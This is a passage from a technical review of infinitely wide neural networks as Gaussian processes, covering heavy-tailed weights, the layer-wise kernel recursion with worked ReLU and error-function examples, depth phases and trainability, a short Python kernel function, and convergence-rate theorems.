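For r near 1, the rate function is close to (r − 1)²/4, which corresponds to the variance 2/N of a linear network. This Gaussian approximation is inaccurate farther from r = 1. At N = 100, it underestimates the factor for a kernel twice its typical size, giving 10⁻¹¹ where the exact rate function gives about 2 × 10⁻⁷. For a kernel half its typical size, it overestimates the factor, giving 2 × 10⁻³ instead of 6 × 10⁻⁵.

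ReLU units give a simple check of γ at C = 0. The kernel at one input is exactly zero when all N units are off, which happens with probability 2^(−N). This matches the supremum, which gives γ(0) = ln 2 and so exp(−N ln 2) = 2^(−N). For linear units γ(0) is infinite, because a linear unit's output is exactly zero with probability zero.

The rate function also explains why the mixture of Gaussians reduces to a single Gaussian. In the integral over kernels, the exponent of the Gaussian factor N(**f**; 0, C) is of order P, while the exponent −Nγ(C) is of order N. When P stays fixed and N grows, the second exponent dominates and the integral concentrates at C = K. If the number of training labels grows along with N, the two exponents are of similar size and the labels can shift the kernel.

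The argument also fails for very large outputs, even with no labels. Under the limiting Gaussian, the probability that the linear network has an output of size y√N at one input falls like exp(−Ny²/2), in units where K = 1. A finite network can also reach this output with a larger kernel, and Papagiannouli and colleagues find the most probable kernel value r by minimising γ(r) + y²/(2r). For y = √2 the minimum is about 0.65, at r = 2, compared with 1 for the fixed kernel. At N = 100 this output is 14 standard deviations from zero, and the exponential factor is about 4 × 10⁻²⁹ for the network and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for the Gaussian process. For large y, the minimum grows like |y| instead of y².

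They also simulated ten million random networks with one hidden layer at each of the widths 32, 64, 128 and 256, and counted how often the output exceeded a threshold proportional to √N. As the width grew, the measured decay rates moved towards the predicted ones. So the Gaussian process describes outputs of ordinary size well in a wide network, but it describes the extreme tail badly at any finite width.

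### Outputs that share features become independent

At finite width, two outputs with separate readout weights are dependent only because they share the random K̂. Once K̂ equals K in every network, the outputs are independent.

The correlation between the squared outputs shows how fast the connection between outputs disappears as the layer widens. At a single input x, the covariance of f_a² and f_b² is the variance of K̂(x, x). With N ReLU units, the correlation between the two squares is 5/(2N + 15), which is 0.29 for one unit, 0.14 for ten and 0.005 for 500.

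In the infinite-width limit, labels for one output don't change the distribution of another. A network that predicts two properties of a molecule from shared features therefore can't use what it learned about the first to learn the second faster. That kind of transfer is one of the usual reasons for having a hidden layer. At finite width, labels for the first output do affect the second slightly, but for a fixed number of labels the effect shrinks as N grows.

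Apollonio and colleagues call the independence "usually undesirable" and credit Neal with noticing the limitation. They also note a related drawback, that hidden units no longer represent important features of the data. Neal addressed the limitation by giving the readout weights heavier tails, so that some stay large.

### Readout weights with infinite variance

The Gaussian limit requires every hidden unit's share of the output variance to vanish as N goes to infinity. Even Gaussian readout weights can break this condition if their variances are unequal enough. Suppose the weight of unit i has variance σ_w²/2^i, for i = 1, …, N. The total variance of the weights approaches σ_w² as N grows, and the first unit always accounts for at least half of it. For ReLU units, the relative variance of K̂(x, x) then tends to 5/3, the same as in a network with three units and equal readout variances. *Beyond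 Gaussian Processes* (Der and Lee, 2005) investigates when independent but differently distributed weights do give a Gaussian limit.

Heavy-tailed weights produce the same kind of dominance by chance. A symmetric stable distribution has the characteristic function exp(−|ct|^β), where c sets its width and the index β (usually written α in this literature) satisfies 0 < β ≤ 2. The distribution is Gaussian at β = 2 and Cauchy at β = 1, and its variance is infinite whenever β < 2. If N independent variables follow such a distribution, their sum divided by N^(1/β) follows it too, so the readout weights need a width of σN^(−1/β), with σ fixed as N grows.

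The calculation for Gaussian weights carries over almost unchanged. With the features fixed,

E[exp(j **t**ᵀ**f**) | Φ] = exp(−(σ^β/N) Σ_i |u_i|^β),

with the same u_i as before. The exponent is again an average over independent units, so it converges to −σ^β E[|u|^β] if this expectation is finite. Here too something becomes deterministic in the limit. But for β < 2 the exponent is not a quadratic function of **t**, and no P × P covariance matrix can describe the result. Der and Lee proved that the network converges to a stable process, whose values at any finite list of inputs follow a multivariate stable distribution. Their result includes weights that merely have tails of the right kind, such as Neal's example of a t distribution with fewer than two degrees of freedom.

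When the weights are Cauchy with width 1/N, some individual weights do not shrink to zero as N grows. The expected number larger than z in absolute value is about 2/(πz) for any large N, so on average 0.64 weights exceed 1 and 6.4 exceed 0.1. By contrast, the largest of 10,000 Gaussian weights with standard deviation 0.01 is typically about 0.04. Neal describes the Cauchy weights in the limit as points from a Poisson process, a random scatter in which the numbers of points in separate ranges are independent.

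One can also see the failure in the empirical kernel. A stable weight has the same distribution as a Gaussian weight whose variance λ_i is itself random and heavy-tailed. Given the features and these variances, the outputs are Gaussian with covariance

Σ_i λ_i **a**_i **a**_iᵀ,

where **a**_i lists the activations of unit i at the P inputs. The few largest λ_i make up a share of the sum that does not vanish, so the sum never settles to a fixed matrix. *Deep neural networks with dependent weights* (2022) derives the limit of this matrix when the λ_i add up to a stable variable, and it is a random matrix that is itself stable.

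As in the prior of Apollonio and colleagues, all weights that leave one hidden unit share the same λ_i, which also makes the outputs dependent. A unit with a large λ_i tends to have large weights to every output, but their signs are independent, so the outputs are uncorrelated. As Neal notes, dependent outputs can share hidden features. If the outputs instead have entirely independent stable weights, they remain independent in the limit.

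Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, drew all weights and biases from stable distributions and derived an explicit layer-by-layer recursion for the limiting process. *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (2021) extends convergence to deep networks whose weights need only lie in the domain of attraction of a stable distribution, meaning that their suitably scaled sums converge to it. In a ReLU network whose input weights are also stable, the product of two heavy-tailed weights has a slightly heavier tail than either weight, so *Large-width asymptotics for ReLU neural networks with α-Stable initializations* (2022) replaces the factor N^(−1/β), where N is the width, with (N log N)^(−1/β). In the same paper, the randomness of the initial weights still affects training at infinite width.

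There are practical reasons to want a prior with heavy-tailed weights. According to *Wide stable neural networks* (2024), researchers have used networks with such weights as priors for reconstructing signals with sharp edges from indirect measurements, and heavy-tailed weights can also arise from ordinary gradient descent. But predictions become much harder. Neal saw no feasible way to do inference directly with the limiting process, and wrote that actual networks "might be useful after all". *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024) avoids part of the difficulty by using a limit that is Gaussian given a random positive scale for each layer, so the matrix formulas for Gaussian processes apply for fixed scales.

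### A random variance shared by all readout weights

Williams explained that the Gaussian limit also fails when σ_w² has its own prior. His example is the inverse gamma distribution, a standard choice for an unknown variance. Integrating out σ_w² then gives the readout weights a multivariate t distribution, in which they are uncorrelated but dependent.

The kernel K̂ is σ_w² times an average over hidden units. The average converges as before, but σ_w² is a single random number and remains random at any width. The outputs in the limit therefore also follow a multivariate t distribution. With four degrees of freedom, an output lies more than four standard deviations from zero with probability 0.005, about 75 times the Gaussian value. Outputs that share σ_w² also remain dependent at infinite width.

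The dependence between the weights causes this, not their individual tails. If each readout weight instead has its own variance, drawn independently from the same inverse gamma distribution, each weight still has a marginal t distribution with four degrees of freedom. But the weights are now independent and have finite variance, so the central limit theorem applies and the limit is a Gaussian process.

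Williams recommends leaving the shared variance out of the analytic calculation. Only the variance and a few similar constants then need to be sampled numerically, and these are far fewer than the weights. Even this sampling is unnecessary for one choice of priors. Apollonio and colleagues cite a result that when the readout variance and the observation noise variance both follow an inverse gamma distribution, the posterior of the infinitely wide network is a Student-t process, which is like a Gaussian process but with t-distributed values.

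## Computing the kernel layer by layer

Each hidden unit acts as an output of the layer beneath it, so the integral over the readout weights applies to every layer of a deep network. Repeating the integral from the input upwards gives the kernel at any depth.

### The chain of kernels

Number the hidden layers 1 to L, let N_l be the width of layer l, and write h_iˡ(x) for the pre-activation of its unit i. Every weight has variance σ_w² divided by the number of units (or input coordinates) in the layer below, and every bias has variance σ_b². The pre-activations of the first hidden layer then have the covariance

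K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² xᵀx′/d,

which is not random. Each hidden layer has its own empirical kernel,

K̂ˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/N_l) Σ_i φ(h_iˡ(x)) φ(h_iˡ(x′)).

Given the activations below, the pre-activations in layer l have covariance K̂ˡ⁻¹ and the outputs have covariance K̂ᴸ. The distribution of each kernel depends only on the kernel directly beneath it, so the prior over outputs is

p(**f**) = ∫ N(**f**; 0, K̂ᴸ) p(K̂ᴸ | K̂ᴸ⁻¹) ⋯ p(K̂¹ | K⁰) dK̂¹ ⋯ dK̂ᴸ.

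Lee and colleagues derive this formula in an appendix. It holds at any finite widths and no longer contains the weights. A network with 1,000-dimensional inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 units has about three million weights, but for two inputs x and x′ the integral is over only nine numbers, three for each kernel.

Given K̂ˡ⁻¹, the kernel K̂ˡ is an average over N_l independent units, so its variance shrinks like 1/N_l. When the first layer becomes infinitely wide, K̂¹ settles on a fixed matrix K¹. The second layer then has pre-activations with the fixed covariance K¹, and its kernel settles on K² when it becomes wide in turn. The limiting kernels obey the recursion

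Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(u′)],

where u and u′ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) and Kˡ⁻¹(x′, x′), and covariance Kˡ⁻¹(x, x′). The output of the network is a Gaussian process with kernel Kᴸ. This argument widens the layers one after another. Letting them all grow together takes more work, which the next section describes.

The recursion needs only three numbers from the layer below for each pair of inputs, so one can compute each entry of the P × P matrix without using the other inputs. The data enter only through K⁰, which depends on the inner products of the inputs. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way therefore leaves the kernel unchanged, so the prior of a fully connected network contains no information about which pixels are neighbours.

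### ReLU units

For ReLU the expectation has a closed form. Suppose first that u and u′ have variance 1 and correlation cos θ. One can build such a pair from a random point in the plane with two independent standard Gaussian coordinates. If the point lies at distance r from the origin in direction ψ, then u = r cos ψ and u′ = r cos(ψ − θ) have the right variances and correlation. The product φ(u)φ(u′) is nonzero only if both are positive, which restricts ψ to the range from θ − π/2 to π/2. The direction is uniform and independent of r, and E[r²] = 2, so

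E[φ(u) φ(u′)] = (1/π) ∫ cos ψ cos(ψ − θ) dψ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π),

with the integral over that range. ReLU also satisfies φ(az) = aφ(z) for positive a, so other variances only contribute their square roots as factors:

Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) Kˡ⁻¹(x′, x′)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where cos θ is now the correlation between x and x′ under Kˡ⁻¹. For x = x′ the angle is zero and the formula reduces to σ_b² + (σ_w²/2) Kˡ⁻¹(x, x).

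This is the arc-cosine kernel of Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, with weight and bias variances added. They computed it for every nonlinearity that equals zⁿ for positive z and zero otherwise. The name comes from the step function, n = 0, whose kernel is 1 − θ/π in their scaling. They used the kernels in support vector machines, which need a kernel but no prior over functions. Multilayer kernels performed well only if every layer above the first used n = 1, the ReLU. Cho and Saul had no formal explanation, but suspected that the size of the input matters. The ReLU kernel preserves it, while the step function discards it and higher powers distort it.

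### Two inputs and three hidden layers

For σ_w² = 2, σ_b² = 0 and the orthogonal inputs x = (1, 0) and x′ = (0, 1), K⁰ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. A ReLU layer with these weight and bias variances leaves the diagonal of the kernel unchanged, so both diagonal entries stay at 1 and only the correlation changes.

| Kernel | Correlation of x and x′ | Angle θ |
|---|---|---|
| K⁰ | 0 | 90° |
| K¹ | 0.318 | 71.4° |
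| K² | 0.494 | 60.4° |
| K³ | 0.605 | 52.8° |

The first step gives a correlation of 1/π ≈ 0.318. A first-layer unit's pre-activations for the two inputs are independent, but its ReLU activations are never negative and have mean 1/√(2π). Their product therefore has mean 1/(2π), and multiplying by σ_w² = 2 gives 1/π. For the second step, cos θ = 0.318 gives θ = 1.247, π − θ = 1.895 and sin θ = 0.948, so the new correlation is (0.948 + 1.895 × 0.318)/π = 0.494.

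With three hidden layers, observing f(x) = 1 exactly thus moves the predicted mean of f(x′) from 0 to 0.605 and lowers its variance from 1 to 0.634. Without a nonlinearity, the correlation would stay at zero and the observation would not change the prediction for f(x′). Opposite inputs x and −x are one layer behind orthogonal ones. No ReLU unit is active at both x and −x, so their correlation goes from −1 to 0 in the first layer and to 0.318 in the second.

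### The error function and Gaussian bumps

Williams found the corresponding formula for the error function, erf(z) = (2/√π)∫₀ᶻ exp(−t²) dt, whose graph is S-shaped like that of tanh. In the present notation,

Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (2/π) arcsin( 2Kˡ⁻¹(x, x′) / √((1 + 2Kˡ⁻¹(x, x))(1 + 2Kˡ⁻¹(x′, x′))) ).

He derived it for a single hidden layer, but it holds at every layer because the pre-activations are all Gaussian in the limit. The kernel is not stationary, because it depends on where the inputs lie relative to the origin and not only on x − x′. For inputs of very large norm, nearly all units saturate at +1 or −1, and the expectation of φφ′ in the first layer tends to 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs. In this limit, the hidden features of opposite inputs have correlation −1.

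His other formula is for units that compute exp(−|x − c|²/(2σ_g²)), a function of the input's distance from a Gaussian random centre c. Their kernel is a squared exponential in x − x′, multiplied by a factor that decays as either input moves away from the origin. If the centres are spread very widely, the decay disappears and only the squared exponential remains.

### Other nonlinearities by table

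For some nonlinearities, such as tanh, the two-dimensional Gaussian average has no known closed form and requires numerical integration. Doing this separately for every pair of inputs and every layer takes a lot of computation. The 50,000 MNIST training images form 1.25 billion pairs, so if each average uses a grid of 501 × 501 points, one layer takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ evaluations.

Lee and colleagues avoid this by rescaling all inputs to the same length. The variance is then the same for every input within a layer, and the average depends on only two numbers, the variance and the correlation. They compute this average once on a grid of 501 variances and 500 correlations and store the results in a table. They then find each entry of the next kernel by interpolating between neighbouring table entries. They can use the same table for all layers and datasets because it depends only on φ.

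Building the table takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ evaluations, roughly 5,000 times fewer than the direct method needs for one layer. In the reported experiments, this took between seven and eight minutes on six processors. Each layer of the full MNIST kernel took 90 to 140 seconds on 64 processors, less time than solving the linear equations for the predictions.

### What happens at great depth

In the ReLU example the correlation keeps rising, to 0.87 after ten hidden layers and 0.996 after a hundred. At infinite depth every pair of inputs has correlation 1, so a function drawn from the process takes the same random value at every input.

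Whether this happens depends on how one layer transforms the correlation. Suppose the variance has settled at a value q* that the recursion leaves unchanged, and let C(c) be the correlation after one more layer if it was c before. Then C(1) = 1, because identical inputs stay identical. If one expands C(c) in powers of c, all the coefficients are zero or positive (they are squares of the coefficients of φ in Hermite polynomials, apart from the contribution of the biases). Between 0 and 1 the graph of C therefore rises and, for any nonlinear φ, curves upwards. Its slope at c = 1 is

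χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²],

where z is a standard Gaussian. If χ₁ is at most 1, the graph lies above the diagonal for every c below 1, so each layer raises the correlation and it tends to 1. If χ₁ is greater than 1, the graph crosses the diagonal at exactly one lower point c*. Even inputs that are almost identical then move apart until their correlation reaches c*.

These two regimes are called the ordered and chaotic phases. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) described them for tanh networks in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, and interpreted χ₁ as the factor by which one layer multiplies the squared size of a small perturbation. The biases are the same for all inputs and make their representations more similar, while the random weights and the nonlinearity make them less similar. When σ_w² is small, the biases dominate and c* = 1. As σ_w² grows,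 c* falls below 1 and approaches 0.

The error function shows both phases in simple numbers. If σ_b² + σ_w²/3 = 1/2, the variance 1/2 reproduces itself in every layer, and the formula above reduces to

C(c) = 2σ_b² + (4σ_w²/π) arcsin(c/2).

The table follows two inputs whose first-layer pre-activations have correlation 0.5, for three networks of this kind.

| σ_w² | σ_b² | χ₁ | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 10 layers | Limit |
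|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.741 | 0.926 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 1.36 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.531 | 0.583 | 0.704 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.483 | 0.449 | 0.341 | 0 |

In the limit, none of the rows gives a useful prior. When χ₁ is at most 1, the sampled functions become constant. In the third row, the outputs at different inputs become independent, so training data give no information about new inputs.

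### Depth scales and trainability

Near the limit c*, each layer multiplies the remaining distance by the slope of C at c*. The distance thus decays like exp(−l/ξ_c), with

ξ_c = −1/ln C′(c*).

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) introduced this depth scale. In the ordered phase, c* = 1 and the slope is χ₁. For the three networks in the table, ξ_c is 1.7 layers, infinite and 22 layers. At χ₁ = 1, the edge of chaos, the approach is no longer exponential, and the gap between the correlation in the second row and 1 eventually shrinks only like 6/l. The variance has its own depth scale, which stays finite and is much shorter for tanh. In Poole and colleagues' tanh networks, which had 1,000 units per layer, variances typically settled within about 4 layers and correlations within about 20.

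The slope χ₁ also governs the gradients used in training, which are the derivatives of the error with respect to the weights. During backpropagation, each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by about χ₁, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients in random networks with 240 layers of 300 units and found exponential decay or growth over many orders of magnitude.

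They then tested whether depth scales predict which networks can learn by training tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers and σ_w² between 1 and 4 on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The networks learned their training data if their depth was below about 6ξ_c, regardless of the dataset, the training time and the optimiser. If the rule carries over to the error function, the network in the first row of the table could be trained with up to about 10 layers and the one in the third row with up to about 130. The factor 6 is empirical, and they do not explain it.

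Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, removes the edge of chaos. Two copies of the same input pass through different random subsets of units, so their correlation c falls below 1 and c = 1 is no longer a fixed point. Even when dropout switched off only 1% of units, it limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

The Gaussian process has a similar limitation, even without gradient-based training. Lee and colleagues found that its predictions were most accurate for weight and bias variances near the line χ₁ = 1, and that accuracy dropped faster away from this line for deeper kernels. The difference between Kᴸ and its infinite-depth limit contains the information about the data. Once this difference is smaller than the rounding error, the predictions are no better than guessing.

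Starting a network at the edge of chaos is not sufficient for good predictions. *Deep Information Propagation* measured how well networks fit their training data and did not try to optimise accuracy on new data. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) cites studies in which starting there did not by itself lead to good generalisation.

ReLU networks behave differently because the nonlinearity has no upper bound. Without biases, C does not depend on σ_w², so the correlation tends to 1 for any σ_w². The weight variance affects only the output variance, which each layer multiplies by σ_w²/2. Over 100 layers the output variance grows about 14,000-fold for σ_w² = 2.2 and shrinks to about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of its initial value for σ_w² = 1.8. With biases, it converges to σ_b²/(1 − σ_w²/2) if σ_w² is below 2 and grows without limit otherwise. At σ_w²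 = 2 and σ_b² = 0 the output variance is constant, and the correlation differs from 1 by about 9π²/(2l²) for large l, so a kernel with many layers still distinguishes inputs.

Until recently, only ReLU and its close relatives gave this exactly constant variance. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) obtains it with smooth functions by randomly assigning each unit either tanh, which makes the variance collapse with depth, or Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, which makes it grow. At one mixing fraction, the two effects cancel and the variance no longer depends on depth.

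### Which functions the kernels favour

The formulas above cover both cases Neal described, smooth functions from smooth units and jagged functions from step units. The error function's kernel is smooth at x = x′, while the step kernel 1 − θ/π has a kink there.

ReLU lies in between. *Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) covers nonlinearities that are smooth everywhere except at zero and classifies them by s, the order of the first derivative that jumps there. The step function, which itself jumps, has s = 0, and ReLU, whose slope jumps, has s = 1. In a network with random biases, the sampled functions have smoothness s + 1/2, which is roughly the number of derivatives they have and may be a fraction. For ReLU this gives 3/2, which Holzmüller and Schölpple prove for inputs on a circle or an ordinary sphere. These functions have a slope everywhere, but the slope varies as irregularly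 as Brownian motion.

The extra half comes from the infinite width. A network with N step units and one input has at most N jumps, each of size about 1/√N. As N grows, the jumps become denser and smaller, just as a random walk with many small steps becomes Brownian motion. The limit is continuous, although finite networks of this kind are not.

The preference can also be described by frequency. On a circle, a random function from the prior is a sum of waves with independent random amplitudes. For ReLU networks with biases, the typical amplitude at a high frequency k is proportional to 1/k². For one layer of step units it is proportional to 1/k, and for tanh, GELU and other infinitely smooth functions that are not polynomials, it falls faster than any power of k. The Gaussian process therefore needs more data to learn a rapidly varying function than a slowly varying one, and the difference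 is greatest for smooth units. With biases, the typical amplitude is still positive at every frequency for all these networks, so the prior does not exclude any frequency.

Some choices of nonlinearity, depth and biases rule functions out. A network with three hidden layers of quadratic units computes only polynomials of degree 8 or less. A tanh network without biases satisfies f(−x) = −f(x) at any depth. With one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, the difference f(x) − f(−x) is always a linear function of x, because φ(z) − φ(−z) = z. Adding a second hidden layer removes this restriction.

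Holzmüller and Schölpple show that when s is finite and at least 1, networks with biases have the same smoothness at every depth, and their kernels are equivalent up to constant factors. Earlier work concluded from the same result for ReLU that kernels cannot account for the benefits of depth in practice. However, the constant factors can still matter for a finite dataset. Cho and Saul found that kernels with several layers often classified images better than kernels with one, in two tasks with 8,000 and 12,000 training examples.

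Step units are an exception, because each further layer makes the function rougher. For example, if the units output the sign of their pre-activation and there are no biases, the network's outputs for two inputs at an angle of 0.01 radians have a correlation of 0.994 with one hidden layer, 0.928 with two and 0.757 with three. With ReLU units, the correlation stays above 0.9999 in all three cases.

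The weight variance also changes the functions, though not their smoothness class. At a fixed pre-activation variance, each smooth layer multiplies the mean squared slope of the random function by χ₁. After 20 layers, typical slopes are about 2.7 times larger for the network in the third row of the error function table than for a network at the edge of chaos, and about 400 times smaller for the network in the first row. Poole and colleagues fed a circle of inputs through random tanh networks and saw large weights turn it into an increasingly tangled curve. They proved that in the chaotic phase the curve's total curvature grows exponentially with depth but not with width, and that no shallow network can compute such functions efficiently.

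### Software

For fully connected ReLU networks, the recursion fits in a few lines of Python:

```python
import numpy as np

def relu_kernel(X, layers, sw2=2.0, sb2=0.0):
    K = sb2 + sw2 * X @ X.T / X.shape[1]
    for _ in range(layers):
        s = np.sqrt(np.diag(K))
        S = np.outer(s, s)
        c = np.clip(K / S, -1, 1)
        t = np.arccos(c)
        K = sb2 + sw2 / (2 * np.pi) * S * (np.sin(t) + (np.pi - t) * c)
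    return K
```

Each row of `X` is one input, and `relu_kernel(np.eye(2), 3)` returns the matrix K³ of the worked example. For the error function, only the last line of the loop changes. Rounding errors can push a correlation slightly above 1, where the arc cosine is undefined, so the code clips the correlations.

The best-known library for larger architectures is Google's *Neural Tangents*, which builds on JAX, a Python package for numerical computing. It computes both the NNGP kernel and the neural tangent kernel, and can derive them automatically for nonlinearities that act on each unit separately. It can still be installed, but Google no longer maintains it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed its repository as archived in May 2025, with the last code change on 1 March 2024 and 69 issues open. An archived repository accepts no changes, so anyone who relies on the library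 may have to keep an older version of JAX. Lee and colleagues also published the code for their lookup table.

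## Proofs and rates of convergence for deep networks

The recursion for the limiting kernel assumes that each layer receives exactly Gaussian pre-activations with a fixed covariance. In a finite-width network, this is false from the second hidden layer on. A proof has to show that the resulting error goes to zero as the layers widen, and a useful proof also shows how fast.

### Why depth complicates the limit

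The units of the second hidden layer share the random kernel K̂¹ of the first, so the classical central limit theorem does not apply to them directly.

ReLU units with σ_w² = 2, no biases and one input with K⁰(x, x) = 1 show the effect. K̂¹(x, x) has mean 1 and variance 5/N₁. For a fixed K̂¹, the second kernel has mean K̂¹ and variance 5(K̂¹)²/N₂. Adding both sources of randomness gives

Var K̂²(x, x) = 5/N₁ + 5/N₂ + 25/(N₁N₂).

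If the first layer has 100 units, K̂² has a standard deviation of at least 22 percent, however wide the second layer is.

### Widths that grow one after another or together

Lee and colleagues avoid this dependence by letting N₁ go to infinity first, then N₂, and so on. This limit is correct, but it makes each layer far wider than the next, unlike a network with 1,000 units in every layer. The sequential argument doesn't rule out error terms such as N₂/(N₁ + N₂), which tends to 0 if N₁ goes to infinity first but equals 1/2 whenever the two widths are equal.

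For Gaussian weights and finitely many inputs, integrating out one layer at a time shows that the finite-width kernels K̂ˡ converge to their limits Kˡ as all the widths grow, whatever the ratios between the widths. The proof is by induction, starting from K⁰, which is not random. Write F for one step of the recursion, so that Kˡ = F(Kˡ⁻¹), and suppose that K̂ˡ⁻¹ converges to Kˡ⁻¹. Given K̂ˡ⁻¹, the next kernel K̂ˡ has mean F(K̂ˡ⁻¹), and its variance is at most a constant divided by N_l as long as K̂ˡ⁻¹ is near Kˡ⁻¹. So K̂ˡ is close to F(K̂ˡ⁻¹), which is close to F(Kˡ⁻¹) = Kˡ because F is continuous. The argument requires φ to be continuous and to grow no faster than a polynomial.

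Matthews and colleagues proved the simultaneous limit by working directly with the sum over units. Their first version covered only ReLU and particular growth rates. The later theorem allows any continuous φ with |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u|, for constants c and m, and any strictly increasing widths, such as n, n² and n³ in successive layers. The proof first reduces the problem to weighted sums of finitely many outputs, as in the one-layer case. The terms of such a sum are dependent but exchangeable, meaning that reordering the units leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The proof therefore replaces the classical central limit theorem with one for exchangeable variables, published by Blum and colleagues in 1958. Its main condition is that the squares of two different terms become uncorrelated. Matthews and colleagues verify the conditions layer by layer, starting nearest the input.

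They also measured the convergence by passing 10 random four-dimensional inputs through 2,000 random ReLU networks and comparing the outputs with 2,000 draws from the Gaussian process. They repeated each experiment 20 times. They compared the two distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's average values under the two distributions, over a fixed class of smooth functions. At every depth the discrepancy fell as the networks widened. Deeper networks started further from the limit and approached it more slowly. The same happened when the widths rose from layer to layer (for example 50, 100, 150) and when they fell. These measurements confirm the trend, but 2,000 samples are too few to resolve small discrepancies well enough to determine a rate.

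### Weights that are not Gaussian

Boris Hanin removed the assumption of Gaussian weights. His theorem, as restated in Celli's *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026), requires independent weights with mean zero, the usual 1/N variance and finite moments of every order. The derivative of the nonlinearity must grow no faster than a polynomial, so ReLU and tanh qualify. The limit is the same Gaussian process for uniform, Gaussian or two-valued weights, a property that probabilists call universality.

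Universality has two exceptions, the biases and the input weights, because neither shrinks as the network widens. Each output has only one bias, so a uniform bias would make the limit a Gaussian plus a uniform variable. Hanin's theorem therefore keeps the biases Gaussian. The number of input coordinates stays fixed, so the distribution of the input weights changes the limiting kernel, although the limit is still Gaussian. For ReLU units and the orthogonal inputs x = (1, 0) and x′ = (0, 1), Gaussian input weights gave a correlation of 0.318 after one hidden layer. If each input weight is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, each unit is active at x with probability 1/2, independently of whether it is active at x′, and the correlation is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

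### The rate for one input

A rate of convergence requires a distance between distributions. The p-Wasserstein distance is the smallest value of E[|X − Y|^p]^(1/p) over all joint distributions of X and Y in which X follows one distribution and Y follows the other. For Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviations 1 and 1.1, the 2-Wasserstein distance is 0.1. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

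Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* that, for one input, the total variation and 1-Wasserstein distances between a network's output and its Gaussian limit are at most of order 1/N when the hidden widths are proportional to N. They assume Gaussian weights and biases, a fixed depth, a positive limiting variance in every layer, and a nonlinearity that is smooth or piecewise linear and grows no faster than a polynomial. They also prove a lower bound of order 1/N, so the rate cannot be improved, even by comparing the output with a Gaussian of exactly the same variance.

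Earlier bounds were of order 1/√N. To see where the improvement comes from, fix the hidden weights and write the output as √K̂ Z, where Z is a standard Gaussian. The direct comparison sets it against √K Z with the same Z. The gap is then of order 1/√N, because K̂ fluctuates by that much. But the theorem concerns the distribution over all networks, and its density at f is the average of g(f; K̂), the Gaussian density with variance K̂. Expanding around K gives

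E[g(f; K̂)] ≈ g(f; K) + E[K̂ − K] ∂g/∂K + ½ E[(K̂ − K)²] ∂²g/∂K².

In the middle term, contributions from networks whose kernel is too large cancel those from networks whose kernel is too small. With one hidden layer, E[K̂] equals K exactly, and in deeper networks the two differ by order 1/N. The last term contains the variance of K̂, which is also of order 1/N.

For one hidden layer of 500 ReLU units, the Gaussian with a single network's variance K̂ is on average 0.019 from the limit in total variation, about ten times as far as the mixture over all networks, which is about 0.0018 away.

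### Several inputs

For several inputs, Favaro and colleagues proved a bound of order 1/√N in the convex distance, which is like total variation but considers only convex sets of outputs. They conjectured that the true order is 1/N. Dario Trevisan soon proved 1/N for all p-Wasserstein distances, and Celli and Giovanni Peccati proved it for total variation in 2025. Both results assume that the limiting kernel matrix is invertible. If it is singular, the best known rate for Gaussian weights is still 1/√N, which Andrea Basteri and Trevisan proved in the 2-Wasserstein distance for Lipschitz φ, meaning that the slope of φ is bounded.

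*Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) extends the 1/√N rate to networks that use the same weight matrix more than once. The proof compares the finite and infinite networks one operation at a time, feeding the same Gaussian noise to both.

*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) bounds the distance between a network with one hidden layer and a Gaussian process during training by gradient descent. At a fixed test input, the bound still vanishes as the width grows if the training time grows no faster than a power of the width.

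### Rates for general weights

The 1/N argument requires the output to be exactly Gaussian for fixed features, which fails if the readout weights aren't Gaussian. Skewed weights, for example, give the output a skewness of order 1/√N when the units are ReLUs. If each unit outputs the sign of its input and each readout weight is ±1/√N, the output of a network with 100 units is exactly zero with probability 0.08. The output then takes only finitely many values, so its total variation distance to any Gaussian is 1 at every width. Adding a Gaussian bias to the output makes its distribution continuous.

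Balasubramanian and Ross (2026), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, need no condition on the limiting kernel and let the widths grow at any relative rates, but their bound shrinks slowly. With L hidden layers of width N, and enough finite moments, their 1-Wasserstein bound shrinks almost like N^(−1/6ᴸ). For three hidden layers the exponent is −1/216, so the factor is still 0.97 at N = 1,000. The rate worsens with depth because their proof smooths the test functions again at every layer, and they suspect the true rate is better.

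Celli proves a convergence rate of 1/√N at any fixed depth for Lipschitz nonlinearities and Gaussian biases. The rate holds in 1-Wasserstein distance for one input and, under further conditions on φ and the limiting kernel, in convex distance for several inputs. The one-input result requires the weights to have a finite moment of order 5 · 2^(L+1), which is the 80th moment for three hidden layers.

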